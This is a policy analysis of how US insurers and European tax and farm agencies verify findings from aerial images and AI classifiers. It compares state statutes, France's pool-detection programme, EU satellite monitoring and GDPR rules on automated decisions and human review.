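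Tennessee joined these states in April 2026, when its regulator told insurers that aerial imagery "should not be the only information utilized" in a decision, according to Insurance Journal's *Another State, Tennessee, Warns Insurers About the Proper Use of Drone Images* (2026). A picture that doesn't accurately reflect a roof's condition can't by itself show that the roof needs replacing.

Rules of this kind work best when the insurer can tell that its evidence is poor, as when an image is blurred or dated three years ago. They work less well when a sharp, recent photograph shows the wrong house, because the image looks reliable and usually no one notices the mistake until the owner sees the picture.

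### Indiana and Georgia let the owner see the picture

Since 1 July 2026, the Indiana Code has required an insurer that uses aerial images "as the sole reason for nonrenewing a policy" to tell the owner how to request copies. The images must be no more than 24 months old, and the insurer must set up an appeal process to correct errors and misunderstandings. The owner gets at least 60 days to cure the defect, counted from the date the insurer identifies the specific problem, and the insurer may assess the work. If the owner proves the defect is gone, the insurer must offer to renew unless it has an unrelated reason not to.

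The promise of renewal strongly protects an owner with a real defect. An owner whose roof was sound all along has a weaker position under the statute, because there is nothing to fix. That owner can appeal, but the statute doesn't state what the insurer must do if the appeal succeeds. Presumably the insurer would renew the policy, and the rules that Indiana's insurance department has to write could make this explicit. Without such a rule, an owner wrongly told they have mould might find it easier to pay for a cleaning and send in the receipt than to appeal.

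The definition of an aerial image may leave another gap. Indiana's definition covers an image "captured from an airborne platform", which plainly includes aeroplanes and drones. A satellite in orbit isn't airborne in the ordinary sense, so an insurer could argue that satellite images, the least detailed kind, fall outside the statute, though a court might well reject such a literal reading.

Georgia's House Bill 1344 applies from 1 January 2027 to admitted insurers (those the state has licensed) that use aerial or satellite images in cancelling or nonrenewing a policy, even if the images are not the sole basis for the decision. *Georgia's 'Strongest Insurance Bill' Kicks in Jan. 1 With Changes on Images* (Rabb, 2026) describes the main duties. The notice must include date-stamped copies of the images or explain how to access them, and the images must date from the 12 months before the decision.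 The insurer must also explain how to appeal and give the policyholder 60 days to fix the problem.

Larry Walker, a Georgia state senator and an insurance agent for 30 years, carried the aerial imagery bill in the Senate. He told the NCOIL committee that the problem had begun about four years earlier and had become a crisis in parts of the state, where insurers dropped large blocks of customers. Owners who called to ask why were told only that the roof was discoloured or that a branch hung over it.

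If owners replace their roofs every 20 years on average, a picture at Indiana's 24-month age limit would show the previous roof on about one house in ten. At Georgia's 12-month limit, the figure would be about one in twenty. Both figures would probably be higher among flagged houses, because owners are most likely to have replaced the roofs that looked worn in an old picture. No age limit removes the problem, and David Tobias of Nearmap warns insurers, in a column that Rabb quotes, that even an image within the limit may predate a completed repair.

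### California passed one bill and lost another

California came close to giving owners a right to ask for a visit. CalMatters' *AB 75* (2025) describes a first attempt, a bill that would have required insurers to tell customers that they might photograph their homes from above. A committee held the bill on 29 August 2025, which usually ends a bill's progress for the year in California.

Its successor went further. Under the full text in CalMatters' *AB 1559* (2026), an insurer could not have ended cover because of an image more than 180 days old unless it had verified the problem as "accurate, persistent, and valid". It could have done so through an in-person inspection or an "alternative verification process", which the bill did not define. Because puddles dry up, the word "persistent" would have helped the San Francisco owner whose insurer photographed her roof just after a rainstorm.

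The owner could have asked for an in-person inspection whatever the age of the image, and only the owner could have chosen a different kind of check instead. The insurer would also have had to hear the dispute before its decision took effect, so the owner would have stayed insured in the meantime. However, the text said only that the owner "may request" an inspection. It set no deadline for carrying one out and didn't explicitly require the insurer to agree.

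The bill exempted images that had contributed to a decision only by helping to build a catastrophe or wildfire risk model, provided the insurance department had reviewed the model. This distinction is sensible because a map of burnable vegetation across a county helps an insurer estimate the likelihood of a fire, and visiting one house wouldn't verify that estimate.

Few people opposed AB 1559 openly. The Assembly passed it by 77 votes to none in May 2026, and CalMatters lists 11 supporters, including the state's insurance department and Near Space Labs, an imaging company. Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara said his department's investigations of complaints had found "serious flaws with companies' practices", according to Insurance Business' *California bill would require insurers to disclose aerial images*. A Senate committee approved the bill on 10 June and sent it to a second committee,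 the last step on its record. The last regular votes of the two-year session took place on 31 August, and unfinished bills don't carry over, so AB 1559 appears to have died without a recorded vote against it.

SB 1301 met more resistance but became law when the governor approved it on 27 September 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB1301* (2026) shows final votes of 63 to 11 in the Assembly and 29 to 7 in the Senate. The law applies from 1 January 2028 and covers home insurance nonrenewals in general, not only those that start with an image. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1301* (2026), the insurer must normally give 90 days' notice, up from 75, with a detailed explanation in plain language. If the owner could fix the problem, the insurer must write to the owner at least 120 days before the policy expires and allow at least 90 days for the work. An owner who used all 90 days would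 leave the insurer about a month to check the result.

The new law also restricts nonrenewals based on a roof's age "under certain circumstances", which might help owners like Cindy Picos, whose insurer decided that her roof had reached the end of its life.

But the two bills seem to have been meant to complement each other, and only SB 1301 became law. It requires the insurer to hand over "all nonaerial imagery" behind its decision. Lawmakers presumably left out aerial images because AB 1559 covered them. From 2028 Californians will therefore have a clear right to see ground-level photographs, but not necessarily aerial ones.

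Owners may have other ways to get the aerial image. The notice must include the information behind the decision, and the insurer must supply any property inspection report it relied on within 15 days of a request. A regulator could decide that a vendor's roof report is an inspection report. An older state law lets people see and dispute personal information that an insurer holds, but it defines this as information that reveals something about an individual, such as their habits, finances or health. A photograph of a roof may not qualify.

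SB 1301 also requires insurers to report to the commissioner every year from April 2029, and the commissioner to publish combined figures from that September. If the reports separate out nonrenewals that began with an image, they could supply the reasons for nonrenewal missing from Czajkowski and Harms's national data.

| State | Legal force | What it covers | Must someone visit? | Other main protection |
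|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | Statute, since July 2026 | Nonrenewals based solely on aerial images | No | Images up to 24 months old; 60 days to repair |
| Georgia | Statute, from January 2027 | Cancellations and nonrenewals that use aerial or satellite images | No | Images up to 12 months old; 60 days to repair |
| California (SB 1301) | Statute, from January 2028 | Home insurance nonrenewals in general | No | Detailed reasons; at least 90 days to repair |
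| Pennsylvania | Guidance, May 2024 | Roof damage seen in aerial images | Yes | Chance to dispute the finding or repair the roof |
| New Hampshire | Guidance, February 2025 | Refusals to insure or renew because of aerial images | Yes, if the owner or applicant disputes the finding | No refusal over cosmetic marks alone |
| Connecticut | Guidance, March 2024 | Nonrenewals over cosmetic marks on roofs | No | Evidence of material damage |
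| North Carolina | Guidance, August 2025 | Underwriting and claims | No, if other evidence settles the question | Recent, clear images; copies for the owner as best practice |

Gabe Firment, a Louisiana lawmaker, told NCOIL that his state passed a law in 2024 on decisions based on aerial images alone. More states may follow. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the insurance law* (2026), introduced in April, would add a section on aerial images to the state's code.

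### What insurers and consumer advocates want

NCOIL has tried since at least 2025 to write a model law so that insurers would not face a different rule in every state. The first version would have applied whenever an insurer used aerial images "as part of the coverage determination". It required images to be no more than 12 months old and required the insurer to send them, or a link to them, with the nonrenewal notice. On 30 September 2025, NCOIL's property and casualty committee passed amendments by 15 votes to 14 and then rejected the whole model law by 16 to 13, according to *Property & Casualty Insurance Committee Interim Committee Meeting* (NCOIL, 2025).

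Joe Roth of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group, asked the committee why lawmakers should hold aerial images to a different standard from any other underwriting tool. He said insurers have always inspected properties, and an image serves the same purpose at lower cost and with less intrusion. Firment pointed out that owners who lost coverage after a visit had no equivalent right to photographs or time for repairs. He feared that small insurers in Louisiana would stop using aerial images and visit every house, at greater cost.

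An aerial image may show the wrong house or be two years out of date. An in-person visit rarely has the first problem and never the second, so some special rules for images are justified, such as a limit on their age. But Firment's comparison is a good one, because an owner who loses cover after a careless visit needs an explanation just as much. SB 1301 addresses this by giving most of its rights to everyone who faces nonrenewal, however the insurer discovered the problem.

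The insurers' cost objection was stronger for some duties than for others. Roth said that a 12-month limit would require more planes and pilots, and that mailing images or maintaining web links would require new computer systems. Paul Martin of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, another insurers' group, told the committee that many companies already produced images on request and that few customers asked for them. His members called the cost of sending images to everyone significant but had struggled to estimate it. Edmond Jordan, another Louisiana lawmaker, noticed that one group said the systems existed and the other said insurers would have to build them.

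This objection isn't very persuasive without a figure, because an insurer that can already find an image when a customer calls should be able to put a link in a letter. Low demand doesn't help the insurers' case much either. Wes Bissett, who represents independent insurance agents, observed that people are unlikely to ask for an image they don't know exists.

It is more plausible that a strict limit on image age would be costly. Lana Theis, a Michigan senator, said that survey planes photograph the state's remote Upper Peninsula about every two years. Under a 12-month limit, an insurer there might have to pay for its own flight. Walker suggested letting each state choose a limit to suit its geography, which would solve Michigan's problem but sacrifice some of the uniformity a model act is meant to provide.

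Matt Lehman, the Indiana lawmaker behind that state's statute, then based a new model act on the statute. NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Aerial Images* (2026), a draft dated 18 May, allows images up to 24 months old, which owners must request if they want to see them. It applies only where images are "the sole reason" for a nonrenewal. Unlike Indiana's statute, which fixes the time owners have to make repairs, the draft ties that time to each state's notice period. A note encourages states to make the notice period at least 60 days.

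The insurers' groups liked this version much better. Martin called it "vastly improved", and the association that Roth represents offered suggestions to settle its remaining concerns. Consumer advocates and agents objected to two of the changes.

One objection was that making owners ask for photographs uses up time they need to appeal, make repairs and find another insurer, as United Policyholders had already argued in *UP comments on NCOIL Aerial Imagery Model Act* (Rogan, 2025). David LeBoeuf, the Massachusetts lawmaker who led the first attempt, told the NCOIL committee that in states with 30 days' notice, an owner who asks promptly might not receive the photographs until day 25, leaving five days to act. The agents were willing to accept images on request if that got the model passed.

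They would not accept the word "sole". Bissett called it a "poison pill" and said he would almost prefer no model at all, because insurers weigh several factors in nearly every decision. If software flags a roof as worn and the insurer's file also shows that the roof is 16 years old, the insurer can cite both. The image is then not the sole reason, and none of the protections apply. Indiana's statute has the same wording and therefore the same weakness.

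Insurers had a reason for wanting a narrower rule. Martin had warned in 2025 that a rule triggered by any use of an image could prevent an insurer from acting on other discoveries. If a photograph showed an overhanging tree and an agent then learned that the owner was running a daycare centre in the house, he thought the insurer might have to renew once the owner trimmed the tree. That reading seems doubtful, since the rejected model allowed nonrenewal for a reason unrelated to the defect in the image, but a dispute over what counts as unrelated could end up in court.

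Bissett proposed a test that handles both cases. The rules would apply if the insurer would have renewed the policy without the image. The insurer in Martin's example would have refused to renew because of the daycare centre, so the rules would not apply. If the insurer normally renews policies on homes with 16-year-old roofs that look sound, the image changed the decision and the rules would protect the owner. An outsider would need to see the insurer's guidelines to apply the test, but a regulator can demand them.

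Martin's other concern in June 2026 was that an owner might repair a defect badly, or be unable to fix it because the wildfire fuel is growing on someone else's land. Theis opposed any requirement to hire a professional, since many owners do good work themselves. The draft already lets the insurer assess the repair, which should address bad workmanship, but it doesn't cover owners who can't remove a hazard on neighboring land, such as an overgrown park.

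Nearmap asked for stricter limits than the consumer advocates did on one point. Bach wanted images no older than 6 or 12 months. Nearmap's *Comments on the NCOIL Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Aerial Images* (2026) proposed a maximum age of nine months and pixels no larger than 7.5 centimetres. The company has an obvious commercial interest, because it photographs cities often and in fine detail. Its proposal would exclude satellite images and some competitors' aerial ones. Nearmap also cited Georgia among states adopting or considering limits of nine months or less, although Georgia settled on 12.

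The resolution standard still has merit. Halving the pixel width from 15 centimetres to 7.5 puts four times as many pixels on each shingle. This makes a shadow harder to mistake for a hole, though it won't reveal a hairline crack. No enacted statute described here sets a minimum resolution, and a blurred picture taken last month would satisfy Georgia's limit on the age of images.

The committee did not vote in June. Lehman hoped to finish the model in Boston in July, or else at the autumn meeting. It is unclear whether NCOIL has since adopted it.

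### What the rules on AI add

A rule about aerial images applies whether a person or a program reads them. State regulators also have general rules about AI, most of which derive from a model bulletin that the NAIC adopted in December 2023. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for governing their AI systems, including those they buy from vendors, with stricter controls where consumers could suffer more harm or where people are less involved in the final decision.

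On that principle, a roof score that automatically triggers a nonrenewal letter needs closer control than one that an underwriter consults. Pennsylvania issued guidance based on the model in April 2024, a month before its notice on aerial images. Insurance Journal's *Insurers Must Physically Inspect to Confirm Damage Cited by Aerial Imagery* (2024) describes guidelines on accountability, monitoring, audits and training, and a reminder that decisions made with AI must comply with ordinary insurance law, so an insurer there can't blame its vendor's AI model for an unsupported nonrenewal.

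The AI bulletin governs an insurer's overall system rather than individual decisions. It doesn't require a person to approve every finding, and it doesn't mention inspecting roofs in person. An insurer could therefore have a well-documented programme and still send a letter about the wrong house. The bulletin also doesn't apply if an employee reads the photograph without any software.

The NAIC's AI evaluation tool could make the bulletin more useful. State examiners can use its questionnaires to ask an insurer where it uses AI, how it governs its systems, which of them are high-risk and what data they rely on. An examiner reviewing a roof model could then ask how often on-site inspections had contradicted it. If the insurer had kept the results, its answer would give the examiner the overturn rate that outsiders lack.

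Hawaii lawmakers have considered putting rules on insurers' use of AI and aerial images into one law. A 2026 bill would set up a framework for insurers' use of any kind of AI, and its introduction also cites property owners who can't rebut errors in aerial images.

### Claims after a disaster

Most of these rules are about losing a policy. The North Carolina and Tennessee bulletins also cover claims, but lawmakers have mostly treated claims separately.

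Florida legislators have proposed requiring a qualified person, not software alone, to decide whether to deny a claim. This would stop an insurer from issuing denials automatically, but it wouldn't necessarily lead anyone to inspect the house, because an adjuster could review the same aerial image at a desk and reach the same conclusion.

Complaints after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 show why that distinction matters. Adjusters who had visited damaged homes estimated the losses, and other adjusters who had never been there later reduced the estimates, according to owners' accounts in the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs fire insurance reforms but vetoes two bills addressing complaints* (2026). People made both decisions, and the owners objected because the later adjusters had less direct evidence than the ones they overruled.

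SB 877 would have required insurers to give owners the original estimate and every revision, so they could see what had changed. It passed with support from both parties and no opposition from the insurance industry. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2026, writing that it would unnecessarily put parts of existing regulations into statute. Carmen Balber of Consumer Watchdog, which co-sponsored the bill, replied that nothing in the state's insurance code entitles owners to the revised estimates.

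Newsom signed SB 876, which doubles the penalties for unfair claims practices during a declared emergency and requires insurers to give a status report on a claim when they change adjusters. An owner would learn from the report that a new adjuster had taken over, but not necessarily that this adjuster had cut the estimate.

### Who enforces the rules?

Indiana's statute is months old, and those in Georgia and California have not taken effect, so courts have had little time to interpret them. Unsettled questions include what "sole reason" means and whether a satellite counts as an airborne platform. Maria Badin's lawsuit against Liberty Mutual in San Diego concerns a notice that arrived before SB 1301 passed, so even a ruling in her favour wouldn't show how the new law works.

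Regulators can act sooner because they already handle complaints. Lara's department has investigated some, and State Farm renewed the Galveston homeowner's policy after Texas officials got involved. But a complaint can save one policy without establishing what the insurer must do for other customers. A regulator would have to check the images, dates and any inspection reports for a batch of nonrenewals to establish that. The check would be simple in Pennsylvania, where each file about roof damage should contain evidence that somebody went to look at the roof.

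## How do tax and building authorities check what images show?

French tax officials examine every suspected undeclared swimming pool on a screen before anyone writes to the owner. AI flags possible pools in aerial photographs, but most of its alerts are wrong. In the programme's trial, nearly all the owners contacted after this check confirmed that they owed tax. The published procedure doesn't include a visit, because a photograph usually shows whether a pool exists and the owner can supply the remaining details. Authorities find it harder to determine whether a structure is legal, when it was built or how people use it.

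### How France finds undeclared pools

A private pool in France raises the property tax on the home. In autumn 2021 the tax authority, the Direction générale des finances publiques (DGFiP), began testing a programme to find pools in nine départements, the French equivalent of counties. A year later it extended the programme, called Foncier innovant ("innovative property"), to the rest of mainland France. Parliamentary reports by the Sénat in 2024 and the Assemblée nationale in 2025 describe the procedure.

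The photographs come from the national mapping agency, whose aircraft cover the country every three years. Each pixel is 25 centimetres across, so a pool of four metres by eight covers about 500 pixels. A neural network classifies each pixel as, for example, building or water, and the software turns the classified pixels into outlines. A second program compares the outlines with planning files, owners' declarations and the cadastral plan, the official map of land parcels and buildings. If a pool appears in the photograph but not in the records, the program reports a discrepancy.

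A local tax official then checks each discrepancy by eye. Some of the "pools" are farm tarpaulins or solar panels. Others are real but belong to a neighbour, because the program can assign a pool to the wrong house if that house is closer than the owner's. Insurers have made similar mistakes with roofs, but a tax official can compare the photograph with the parcel boundaries.

The DGFiP writes to the owner only after this check, and requests a declaration rather than payment. An owner who misses the deadline risks a fine of €150. The back tax can reach four times the annual amount, depending on when the pool was finished. If the owner declares nothing, an official can measure the pool on the photograph and tax it on that basis.

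### What the 30% error rate counted

News reports in 2022 gave the software an error rate of 30%. According to The Connexion's *How French tax authorities are tracking undeclared swimming pools*, the figure came from the CGT, a trade union that represents tax staff. The union said errors ran as high as 30% "in some cases", so 30% was a maximum, and it did not say what the figure was a percentage of. Its examples were tarpaulins, solar panels and industrial tanks mistaken for pools, which suggests it was counting false detections, probably before officials had removed them.

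The DGFiP replied that the rate varied between départements and did not indicate the tool's final performance. The official figure published later was twice as high. The DGFiP told the Assemblée nationale that more than 60% of automatic detections are false positives. But according to *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la lutte contre la fraude*, the DGFiP's August 2022 account of the trial, more than 94% of owners had confirmed that their pools were taxable. The two official figures are compatible because they describe different stages.

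| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% | CGT union | Probably false detections; no total given | Trial, probably before an official's check |
| 3 to 4 pools in 10 | Solidaires union, Réunion | "Errors", of unspecified kinds | Test phase |
| Over 60% | DGFiP, in the 2025 report | Automatic detections that were false positives | Before an official's check |
| Under 6% | DGFiP, 2022 | Owners who didn't confirm that their pool was taxable | After an official's check |

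The Réunion figure comes from a local official of Solidaires, another union, quoted in ActuIA's *AI and tax fraud*. She blamed the island's mountains and dense housing, which make distances harder to judge in a photograph. The DGFiP also delayed using the software overseas until the software no longer reported blue roofs as pools.

Together, the two official figures give a rough estimate of how many false alerts the human check catches. Of 1,000 alerts, about 600 would be false and 400 true. If officials kept all the true alerts and 94% of their letters were right, they would send about 425 letters, 25 of them mistaken. They would therefore have caught about 575 of the 600 false alerts without leaving the office. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different phases of the programme.

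The 94% figure is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. The DGFiP doesn't say whether it covers every owner contacted or only those who replied. An owner's confirmation is good evidence that a pool exists, since owners have little reason to admit to a pool they don't have. It is weaker evidence that the pool is taxable, since some owners may not know the rules well enough to object.

None of these figures includes the pools that the software missed. The CGT warned that shadows from trees or the house could hide a pool. The programme's second round targets untaxed pools that were absent from the first, but a newly found pool may have been missed in the first round or built since.

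### How good software can produce mostly false alerts

Much of a false-positive rate above 60% may come from the comparison with tax records rather than from a failure to recognise pools. The comparison removes the software's correct answers, so mistakes make up a larger share of the remaining results.

Suppose an area has 1,000 pools, 60 of them undeclared. The software finds 95% of both the declared and undeclared pools, and also reports 85 pools that don't exist. That makes 1,035 detections, of which 8% are false. The second program then drops the 893 detections of pools that owners have already declared. Of the 142 detections that remain, 57 are undeclared pools and 85 are mistakes, so 60% of the alerts an official sees are wrong.

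These numbers are invented, apart from the share of undeclared pools, which is close to the trial's result. The same thing will happen wherever most owners have declared their pools. A second campaign in the same area should also produce a higher share of false alerts than the first, because fewer undeclared pools are left to find.

The DGFiP chose to accept many false alerts. It told the Assemblée nationale that a stricter setting would have missed more untaxed property, which it considered unfair to people who pay the tax. This is reasonable because most of the burden of a mistake falls on the official who checks the alert. If the DGFiP skipped that check, it would send at least three wrong letters for every two right ones.

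The high rate may protect officials from automation bias, since people who reject more than half of the software's alerts have little reason to trust it blindly. If the DGFiP improves the software until only one alert in 20 is wrong, it should check whether its staff still catch the errors.

### What the programme collected, and who did the work

The trial added 20,356 pools to the tax rolls, or 5.7% of the pools taxed in the nine départements. The share ranged from 2.6% in Alpes-Maritimes to 12.8% in Ardèche. The DGFiP put the revenue at about €9.8 million, of which €4.1 million was annual tax and €5.7 million covered earlier years. The average owner therefore owed about €200 a year and €280 in back tax.

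By June 2023 the DGFiP had contacted more than 120,000 owners across mainland France, and it expected about €40 million from that campaign. The Sénat considers the project already profitable, since the sums claimed were nearly twice the initial investment. But the budget, which was €24 million for 2021–2023, has grown to €35.2 million overall. It also covers work on buildings, so it overstates the cost of finding pools. The central government pays for the project, while the extra tax goes to local authorities.

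The DGFiP's original estimate may understate the cost of checking. The DGFiP says the estimate included training and the staff recruited for the project, but doesn't mention existing local officials. If 120,000 letters went out and 60% of alerts were false, those officials looked at some 300,000 alerts and rejected about 180,000.

*L'intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques* (2024), by France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, includes Foncier innovant among a few AI systems that the finance ministry expected to save staff. The system instead increased the workload, at least temporarily. The court explains that AI can add work because it finds more irregularities to deal with and because people have to correct its mistakes. It also warns that staff may trust machines too much, but it doesn't measure how often that happens with this system.

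Staff have given mixed accounts. The tax office in Puy-de-Dôme said its teams were reluctant at first but then found that the tool saved them a lot of time. France Urbaine, an association of large cities, argues that the programme should be compared with what the same money would have achieved through physical inspections. That comparison is fair, and the programme probably does well by it, since inspecting 300,000 properties in person would take far longer than looking at 300,000 pictures.

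The unions fear that the DGFiP will use the software to replace surveyors. The number of cadastral surveyors fell from 1,156 in 2015 to 816 in 2025, a decline that began well before the programme. The DGFiP says it has recently increased recruitment. But a shortage of surveyors would weaken the check even if somebody still looked at every picture, because surveyors can tell a terrace from a foundation and are best able to overrule the software.

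Record-keeping is another weakness. DINUM, the French government's digital directorate, told the DGFiP that every change to the algorithm, however minor, must be unambiguously identifiable, and that the documents it had received didn't show that this was the case. Without such a record, nobody can tell whether a jump in false alerts came from new photographs or from a new version of the software.

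### From pools to buildings

Since 2024 the DGFiP has applied the same method to undeclared buildings. By May 2025 it had finished detection in a third of the départements and was sending requests for declarations. The last third of the départements was due in 2026. An MP had complained in the Assemblée nationale that the DGFiP extended the pool search after an unconvincing trial. The 2025 report was more favourable, but concluded that it was still too early to judge the whole programme and recommended a full review.

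Buildings are harder to measure from above than pools, partly because a roof's outline differs from that of the house beneath it. A house with walls 10 metres by 10 and eaves that project half a metre on every side looks 11 metres by 11 from above, which is 21% more area. The DGFiP is using outlines from aerial images to update the cadastral plan, which surveyors traditionally drew from ground measurements. The unions say the results are less precise.

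The procedure is still only partly automated. DGFiP's *Ajout des formes « vues du ciel » au plan cadastral* (2025), a presentation to mapping specialists, describes human analysis after the software compares the shapes and before anything enters the cadastral plan. A reviewer can reject an outline that is obviously wrong, but can't measure a wall hidden under the eaves.

Size errors can matter for pools too. The CGT said that the software had measured one pool at 56 square metres when it was only 28, which could have doubled the extra tax. The DGFiP answered that the algorithm never sets the tax alone. The DGFiP uses the area the owner declares, or an official's measurement if there is no declaration.

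### Why presence is easier to settle than legality, date or use

Even a correctly detected pool may not be taxable. France taxes a pool if it is fixed to the ground and can't be moved without demolishing it, regardless of what it is made of or whether it holds water. From above, a large removable pool can look much like a permanent one. The Assemblée nationale report says that officials often need to exchange arguments with the owner to settle the question.

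The owner can supply the missing evidence, such as an invoice, a photograph of the base or the supplier's instructions for taking the pool down.

Photographs also give only a rough date. If a pool is absent from a 2019 picture and present in one from 2022, somebody built it in between, but the pictures don't show in which year. At the trial's average of about €200 a year, that uncertainty could change the back tax by about €600. A dated invoice would establish the year, which a site visit probably wouldn't.

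English planning authorities generally can't act against an unauthorised building more than ten years after its completion, or four years for many older buildings, so a case can depend on the completion date. A series of old aerial photographs can be better evidence of that date than a visit, because an inspector who sees a weathered shed today can only guess its age.

Whether an extension is lawful depends on its permit, the local plan and any exemption for small structures, so the same extension may be lawful on one street and unlawful on the next. Software can compare a building's outline with a list of permits, but it may find no match simply because the permit is in a paper file or under an old address. Somebody has to search the files before the authority accuses the owner.

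It is harder still to tell from an image how a structure is used. DINUM mentions the AIGLE project in the département of Hérault, which targets *cabanisation*, the construction of dwellings, often makeshift, on land where people may not build. An image can show a cabin or a caravan in a field, but it can't easily show whether a family lives there or a farmer keeps tools in it. This can determine both the offence and how an order to clear the land would affect anyone living there.

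### How other tax authorities handle the same problem

Greece had an early success without modern AI. The New York Times reported in 2010 that 324 residents of Athens's wealthy northern suburbs had declared a pool on their tax returns, while investigators studying satellite photographs counted 16,974 pools there. A gap that large proves widespread evasion even if the investigators miscounted hundreds of pools, but the total can't replace a check on each address because it doesn't show which households evaded tax.

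From 2013, Spain's land registry ran a special campaign against undeclared buildings and extensions, using aerial images among other evidence. Under the law that set up the campaign, the registry could begin by sending the owner a proposed correction if nobody else was affected. The owner then had only 15 days to object. If the owner did not object, the proposal became final and the owner paid a flat fee of €60 instead of a penalty.

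That procedure costs little and works well when the finding is right, but if the finding is wrong, an owner who is away for three weeks can lose by default. In France, officials first send the owner a letter asking a question, although an owner who ignores it may still get a bill based on an official's measurement.

In its *Standard on Mass Appraisal of Real Property* (2017), the International Association of Assessing Officers, a professional body, advises American assessors to physically inspect each property at least every four to six years. They may do a routine review from images in the office instead if somebody has already inspected the property and the area has a reliable way of spotting changes, such as building permits.

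The standard also covers image quality. For towns, it specifies overhead pictures in which each pixel covers about 15 centimetres of ground or less, and slanted pictures from four directions. Street-level pictures must be sharp enough to verify a building's quality and condition. Some insurers appear to judge condition from an overhead picture alone, which an assessor following the standard would not do.

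The standard recommends a visit when the images show significant construction, when the property is sold or after a disaster. An assessor can therefore use images to confirm that little has changed, but should visit when something has. The insurers in the disputed cases instead treated an apparent change in the image as grounds for the letter.

### Satellite, photograph, visit

The European Union's farm subsidies are the most developed example of checking in stages. The EU pays farmers largely by the hectare, and national agencies used to check about 5% of claimants each year, either on the farm or with detailed images. New rules in 2018 let agencies monitor every field by satellite instead. Since 2023 every member state has had to run such a system, though agencies still visit farms to check conditions that satellites can't show.

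The EU's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph a field about every five days, weather permitting, with pixels ten metres across. One image shows less detail than a French tax photograph, but a season of them can show when a crop came up and when somebody cut a meadow. Software compares the images with the farmer's claim. Agencies commonly mark a field green if it matches the claim, red if it doesn't, and yellow if the images are inconclusive.

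For a yellow field, the agency can ask the farmer to take a photograph with a phone app that records the place and time. If that doesn't settle the question, it sends an inspector. Farmers can also correct a claim after a warning, so an honest mistake needn't lead to a penalty.

Suppose an agency monitors 10,000 fields. The satellites settle 9,000, and the agency asks for photographs of the other 1,000. If 700 photographs answer the question, inspectors need to visit 300 fields, or 3% of the total. (These numbers are invented, and a region of small or cloudy fields would need many more visits.)

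The method works because each stage adds new evidence, and the location record makes it harder to send a photo of the wrong field. Farmers still choose what to photograph, which is one reason to keep inspectors in reserve.

The stages of checking don't catch a field that was wrongly passed based on satellite images, because nobody asks about it. EU law therefore requires each country to assess the quality of its monitoring every year and correct any weaknesses it finds. American insurers have no general duty to do the same for roof scores.

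A 2020 European Court of Auditors report, *Using new imaging technologies to monitor the Common Agricultural Policy*, found that 15 paying agencies in five countries had used the satellite method for some payments in 2019. Progress was slower on environmental and climate requirements, many of which satellites can't verify on their own. The pattern resembles the one for pools, in that an image from above readily shows that a field is grass but may not show what the farmer spread on it.

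A similar sequence could work for houses, but most owners can't safely photograph the back of their roof, whereas a farmer can walk into the field. The middle stage would therefore suit a pool, a pile of debris or an overhanging branch much better than a suspected crack beside the chimney.

### When does European law require a person to decide?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people from decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Tax reassessments and cancellations of insurance contracts both have legal effects. A photograph of a house generally counts as personal data once somebody links it to the owner.

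An organisation may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. An insurer that relied on the contract exception would have to provide a human review on request, but Article 22 doesn't require the reviewer to visit the property.

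French law is stricter about public authorities in some respects. According to the Sénat report, automated comparisons of tax data need express legal authorisation. The report also proposes that AI used in tax and benefits should only suggest decisions, never make them. Foncier innovant follows this principle, because an official approves each discrepancy before the letter goes out.

On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice largely stopped companies from avoiding Article 22 by buying a score from someone else and having an employee sign the decision letter. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision.

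The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, claimed to have made no decision.

A roof score could fit this reasoning, because a data firm calculates it, an insurer receives it and an employee may do little more than pass it on. The main argument against this is that SCHUFA's score predicted how a person would behave, while a roof score describes a building. But Article 22 covers automated processing in general, and profiling a person is only one form of it. A court would still have to decide whether a European homeowner could use the SCHUFA ruling against a roof score.

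Owners may also be entitled to a better explanation than many Americans have received. In February 2025, in a case about the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula wouldn't be enough. If the firm claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the person's rights.

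### What counts as meaningful human involvement

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the automated result doesn't meet that standard. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human involvement in blocking several drivers' accounts had been little more than symbolic.

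On the available evidence, the French pool check passes this test. Officials can reject an alert, they consult records as well as the image, and they reject most alerts. A high rejection rate is good evidence that staff are really reviewing the alerts, but a low rate could result from either accurate software or inattentive reviewers. An authority could find out which by adding known false alerts to the queue and counting how many its staff approve.

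An insurer that has an underwriter look at each flagged roof might fail the same test if the underwriter knows little about roofs or sees only the score and one photograph. The guidelines' reference to "all the relevant data" could cover a roofer's report the owner has already sent in, but it is harder to read as a duty to collect new evidence.

### Does the EU AI Act treat these systems as high-risk?

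The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems and include human oversight designed to guard against automation bias. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but not property insurance. An AI model that grades roofs for a home insurer is therefore not high-risk under the insurance entry.

Tax detection isn't on the list either. The Act lists several uses of AI by law enforcement, but its preamble says that systems intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities shouldn't count as law enforcement systems. A search for pools that leads to a request for a declaration is clearly administrative. The Sénat also expected the Act to have limited effects on tax and benefits more generally.

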